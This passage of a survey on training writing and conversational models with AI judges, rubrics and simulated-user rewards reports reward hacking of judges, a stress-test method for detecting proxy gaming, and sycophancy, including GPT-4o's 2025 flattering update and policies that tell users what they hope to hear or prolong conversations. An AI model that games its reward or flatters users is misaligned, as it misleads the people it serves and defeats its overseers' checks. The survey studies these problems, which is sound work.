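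Training the judge and the rubric writer at the same time is unstable, because each learns from the other while the other is changing. The method therefore trains the judge first, with the rubric writer fixed, and then swaps. Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, updates to the rubric writer are noisier early in training, because they depend both on the judge's uncertain verdicts and on how much the rubrics differ.

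Rubric-ARM improved accuracy by 4.7% on average across nine tests of choosing the better answer. It then served as the reward for training policies. In one version, the judge compares each draft with a single reference answer in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as half a win.

This produces a better judge, but it doesn't answer the sceptics. The two models take turns learning from a fixed set of preferences, and their training ends before they are used to reward the policy, so the policy is again trained against a judge that doesn't change. The 4.7% also measures accuracy on fixed pairs, which was a poor guide to long training in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains for the trained policies on six benchmarks, but such scores usually come from programs or other models, so they can't establish that readers would prefer the policies' outputs.

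### Telling the best drafts apart

A third reply is to make rubrics better at discriminating among high-quality answers, which Fan and Yoon describe as the aim of *Chasing the Tail*, an ICLR 2026 conference paper. A trained policy soon stops writing bad stories, so a judge that confuses two bad ones does little harm. But if it confuses excellent stories with merely good ones, it makes that mistake on more and more of the drafts it sees.

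Sharper criteria should delay the point at which real improvement stops and higher scores come mostly from the judge's errors. They may help less against answers that only appear excellent. The Llama policy's answers scored near the top despite being among the worst possible for the user, so a rubric refined on truly excellent answers might never have been tested on anything like them. Fan and Yoon mention the paper only briefly and don't report whether people checked the policies trained in it.

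### Panels and early warnings

A developer could also replace one judge with several. If each of three judges independently missed a particular trick 10% of the time, a majority would miss it only 2.8% of the time. But judges learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier findings that groups of reward models reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, partly because the models share errors.

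That study trained question-answering models on judges' verdicts and found that the policy picks up errors with a pattern, especially a judge's habit of rejecting a recognisable kind of correct answer. If the judges share a doubt about some type of question, the policy learns to decline such questions, even when a jury of judges is used. Random rejections do less harm, as in ordinary training with mislabelled data, where a network learns patterns before it memorises exceptions. For the same reason, a policy might stop using a good kind of story ending if every judge on the panel disliked it.

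The method with the best human evidence looks for signs that a policy has begun to exploit its judge, rather than trying to build a judge that can't be fooled. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) does this with controlled perturbations and a running check on whether the reward still tracks real quality. On 1,200 human-labelled examples covering four tasks and two judges, 74.2% of its alarms were correct and it caught 78.6% of the real cases. The warnings came before quality declined, and acting on them raised the trained models' win rate with human evaluators by 8.3 points.

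About one alarm in four was false, and about one case in five went undetected, so a developer couldn't rely on this method to monitor a long run unattended. The perturbations also need redesigning for each new domain, and people still have to judge the real quality of the writing. That takes less work than labelling tens of thousands of pairs for a reward model, since a person has to read only a sample of drafts every few hundred steps.

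## Whether results from writing carry over to conversation

Nearly all the controlled comparisons between learned reward models, scores and pairwise verdicts used single texts. In the HealthBench tests, which start from a conversation, the policy still writes only one more reply. In an ongoing conversation, the other person's answers depend on the policy's replies, so the value of a reply may show only several turns later.

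Take the man whose dog died this morning and who feels foolish for having cried at work. In one draft, the policy soothes him at once and tells him there is nothing foolish about crying. In another, it asks him what happened, which makes him feel slightly worse. Three turns later he admits that he agreed to have the dog put down and fears he gave up too soon, and the policy can respond to that. In the first conversation the subject never comes up, and the comfort wears off. If we could measure his mood from 0 to 100, it might go like this:

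| | Soothing reply first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 |
| After turn 1 | 45 | 28 |
| After turn 2 | 45 | 34 |
| After turn 3 | 40 | 42 |
| After turn 4 | 40 | 70 |

A judge that scores single turns by their immediate effect gives the soothing reply +15 and the question −2. A judge that scores whole conversations by the last row alone gives the second conversation 70 and the first 40. Subtracting the mean of 55 gives every reply in the second conversation an advantage of +15 and every reply in the first −15. Training now reinforces the question, but it reinforces the three replies after it just as much, even if one of them was clumsy.

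Comparing drafts also becomes harder. The two opening replies answer the same message, so a judge can compare them as it would two stories. By the third turn, the man is talking about his colleagues in one conversation and about the vet in the other, so a verdict on the two third replies mostly reflects which conversation was already going better.

GRPO has the same trouble when it compares a turn's reward with the group's average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore went back to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *SocialRL*, because PPO's extra model can predict the outcome from the current state of each conversation. A reply's advantage then depends on the difference between the result and the prediction. They show that the extra noise in GRPO's updates grows with the square of the gap between this prediction and the group's average. With the same rewards, their PPO policy achieved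 its goals 9.9 percentage points more often than their GRPO policy in conversations with GPT-5.5.

### A simulated user's mood

A language model can play a grieving person and report that person's mood after every reply, which a developer can't ask a real one to do. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this at the Chinese company Tencent in *RLVER*. Their simulator, DeepSeek-V3, receives a character, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, it reasons about how the character feels, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the character's next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

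This reward is a pointwise score from a judge that also plays the user. The paper calls it verifiable because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning, but no outside fact can show that the man's feelings would have scored 70 rather than 50.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy that trained with PPO and reasoned before each reply improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of 100 new scenarios. Its share of failed conversations fell from 76% to 9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 82.4. On everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training, the policy improved from 37.8 to 62.1 but stayed below all five commercial models. When the policy replied without reasoning first, GRPO did better than PPO (68.3 against 61.7).

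Training with a more demanding simulated user produced worse policies. This user hid its intention and responded well to only 33.1% of the supportive strategies tried on it, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary user. The reasoning policy scored 66.4 after training with the demanding user and 79.2 after training with the ordinary one, while the other policy scored 19.8 and 61.7. Policies trained with the ordinary user did better even when tested with the demanding one. A weak policy probably fails nearly every conversation with a demanding user, so its rewards are all low and give it little to learn from.

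These results come from simulated users and language-model judges, so they depend on how well such judges stand in for people. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 15 existing models. Its simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to trust the model, then compares the final state with a realistic good outcome and with a breakdown. People also talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the better one, more than 4,000 times. The rank correlation between their preferences and the simulator's was 0.82 with Qwen3-Max playing the user and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

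Both models used to simulate users ranked higher when they were talking to themselves. Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. People ranked two Gemini models first and second, though neither simulator had placed either of them above fourth. Sampled conversations suggest that people liked how these models put themselves on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

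Zhu and colleagues then trained two Qwen policies with Qwen3-Max as the user, again with a score as the reward. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max as the user and 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so most of its improvement carried over. The 32-billion-parameter policy gained 25.3 and 13.1, so about half of its improvement depended on which model played the user. The human comparisons covered only the 15 existing models, not the two trained policies.

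### Dividing the credit among the turns

Zhu and colleagues use the simulator's running record to decide which replies deserve the credit. The advantage of turn t is

A_t = A + α(p_t − p̄)

where A is the advantage of the whole conversation, p_t is the improvement in the user's state at that turn, p̄ is the average improvement per turn, and α is 15. The added terms sum to zero over a conversation, so they move credit between turns without changing the total. The smaller policy's final score was +22.4 with this method and −4.9 with only the whole-conversation reward. Adding the turn rewards without subtracting their average gave +10.0.

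The example shows a weakness in the method, which can score a reply from the worse conversation above one from the better conversation. In the conversation that opens with a question, the man's mood changes by −2, +6, +8 and +28, an average of +10. The question is 12 points below that average, or 0.12 on the formula's scale from 0 to 1. With only these two conversations in the group, A is +1 for this one and −1 for the other. The question therefore gets 1 − 15 × 0.12 = −0.80. The soothing reply, which is 12.5 points above the average of its own conversation, gets −1 + 15 × 0.125 = +0.88.

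Training would then favour the soothing reply again, although the question earned a higher reward for the whole conversation. Such a complete reversal should be uncommon, because these differences are usually about a hundredth. But the method credits the reply just before the mood improves, and an earlier reply may have caused the improvement.

A judge that reads the finished conversation can look for what caused the outcome. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations in which two language models, each with a private goal, persuade, negotiate or cooperate. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and gives each reply a credit between 0 and 1. The reply's reward is that credit times the final score for reaching the goal. If the judge gave the question a credit of 0.9 and the soothing reply 0.5, and the final scores were 0.70 and 0.40, their rewards would be 0.70 × 0.9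 = 0.63 and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. The credits needn't add up to one, so several replies can earn high rewards.

Yu and colleagues have GPT-4o label each reply after reading the whole conversation, then fit a reward model to those labels. During training, this model replaces GPT-4o and gives each reply a single score based on the conversation so far. On a set of 14 difficult scenarios, the resulting policy scored 7.81 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o labelled each reply without seeing the later turns; the policy then scored 6.69.

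The policy also earned credit for maintaining the relationship and learning about its partner. People and GPT-4o disagreed about how much this helped.

| Policy | GPT-4o's score for reaching the goal | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Credit for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Credit for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People confirmed about half of the total gain over the earlier method, but hardly any of the gain from the two extra kinds of credit. Yu and colleagues argue that the gain is not reward hacking, since the policy improved with five different partners and according to five different judges. But all five judges are language models and may share preferences. The average reply grew from 37 words after imitation training to 77, and the judges may have favored the longer replies.

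In *SocialRL*, a judge instead writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six aspects of every reply, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. The reward for each turn is a weighted pass rate, with more weight on rapport early in the conversation, on the goal in the middle and on a balance of the two at the end. The last turn also receives a score for the outcome. PPO passes later rewards back to earlier turns, so a question can earn credit for what it makes possible. If the rewards were simply the changes in the man's mood, they would total +40 from the first turn on for the question and +10 for the soothing reply.

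Across four tests, this raised the rate of reaching the goal by an average of 9.2 percentage points. People rated 100 conversations, and their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the judge's scores for single turns and at 0.93 or more with its scores for whole conversations. These correlations support the judge's scores, but they aren't a direct human comparison of the trained and untrained policies. The higher correlation for whole conversations also fits the view that an outcome is easier to judge than how much a single reply contributed to it.

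### Trying out a reply before judging it

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reply's effect by continuing the conversation. GPT-4o mini plays the user for the next few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of several continuations. The score combines task success, a judge's rating of engagement and a penalty for length. In the main versions, the policy learns with DPO from pairs of better and worse replies chosen by this reward. Both replies continue the same conversation, so the comparison is fair however much the continuations differ.

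The number of turns considered matters. Two turns past the first reply, the man's mood is 42 if that reply was the question and 40 if it was the soothing one, almost a tie. The real difference appears at three turns. Wu and colleagues chose two as a compromise between the benefit of looking further ahead and the computation it takes.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides the program at once but makes several wrong assumptions, while reply B asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred A, but the reward based on later turns was clearly higher for B. In the document-editing test, policies trained on immediate rewards did worse than those trained on later effects.

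Of these designs, *CollabLLM* has the best evidence from human users. Each of 201 people spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained policy than with the original Llama model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. Of those who used the trained policy, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. The third assistant, the original model prompted to ask questions but not trained to, annoyed people by repeating its questions.

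The study with people shows that the whole method helped writers, but it didn't include a policy trained on immediate rewards, so the evidence for looking ahead comes from simulated users. The policy also learned to ask questions too often. In a separate question-answering test, it answered clear questions directly 72% of the time, down from 90% before training.

### Role-play

Most of these systems use scores, so they can't show whether the advantage of comparisons in fiction carries over to conversation. Role-play offers some evidence that it does. *CPO* (2025) has the policy hold several conversations with the same character and setting, and its judge compares the complete conversations instead of scoring each one alone. This improved the judge's agreement with people by up to 20%. Comparing complete conversations that start from the same point is fairer than comparing the third reply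 from each, but the verdict still doesn't show which turn was good.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) trains a policy to play characters in video scenes, using a reward split into parts. People's choices in pairwise comparisons followed the same overall trends as the machine judge's. In speech, timing matters as well as words, and the reward in *CharDuplex* (2026) covers both. A judge reads the transcript to check whether the policy stays in character, and a program measures when the policy responds and when it lets the other person speak. Removing the timing rewards made the turn-taking slightly worse.

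### The pull towards pleasing the user

In conversation, a policy can earn reward by agreeing with the user, which it can't do when writing a story. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. Together with other changes, this reward had weakened the main one, which had previously limited sycophancy.

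The signal OpenAI named was user feedback, not a judge's verdict, so the episode isn't evidence against judges. It does show how an approval signal can fail. The users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

A thumbs-up rewards a single turn, and the man in the example would probably give it to the soothing reply. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if flattery wears off, but less if the user still wants to hear it at the end.

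In 66 of the 500 training scenarios in *RLVER*, the simulated user wants the policy to agree that they did nothing wrong, and in another 57 they want sincere praise. Plain flattery should fail in the 132 scenarios where the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical analysis. But the policy is rewarded for inferring what the user hopes to hear, whether or not it is true. During training, the policy gave more praise and more of what the paper calls deep empathy, which includes agreeing with the user's view, while advice and analysis stayed rare.

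The opposite case is a user who presses the model to give up a boundary it should keep. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested left such users in a worse state than at the start. The score of their smaller trained policy on these scenes rose from −21.4 to +0.2. However, the score depends only on the user's anger and trust, so a policy could in principle raise it by giving in, and the gain alone can't show whether this policy refused better or less often.

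A policy can also earn a high reward without satisfying the user. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) bases its reward on a simulated user's estimated chance of ending the conversation, and warns that policies may keep users talking by asking pointless questions or making it hard to leave.

Human labels have the same problem. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people's recorded preferences tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. A reward model trained on those preferences would favour such answers too.

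Reward is also only part of the cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to a wrong claim in the prompt. They largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training showed this behavior. These included versions whose later training used only example answers, so a developer who removed every reward for flattery might still have a model that gives way.

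### Rubrics against flattery

A rubric can forbid particular phrases, as Kimi K2's does with opening praise, but a policy can follow that rule and still abandon a correct answer after the user's third objection. *TD-DPO* (2026), which deals with conversations about autism care, cites findings that sycophancy builds up over several turns. A judge that checks one reply at a time may therefore miss it.

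The most direct evidence that a rubric can help comes from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). The paper fits a reward with a separate weight for each criterion to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which had been told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that Gemma still tended to prefer sycophantic answers.

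Because the weight was visible, it could be changed, and a larger penalty greatly reduced how much the ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it. A developer can also require in advance that no undesirable behaviour gets a positive weight. This is an advantage over a learned reward model whose single number hides the same preference. But the test concerns opinions about a text, so it doesn't show whether a policy would hold its position through a long argument.

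Someone also has to decide how much praise is too much. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that this threshold varies between cultures, institutions and users, and its own labels reflect its researchers' judgement. Telling the grieving man that he was a good owner may be kind, but praising a weak business plan as warmly could cost someone their savings. A fixed penalty on praise would treat these cases alike. A rubric written for each conversation could distinguish them, but only if the judge can tell whether the praise is deserved.
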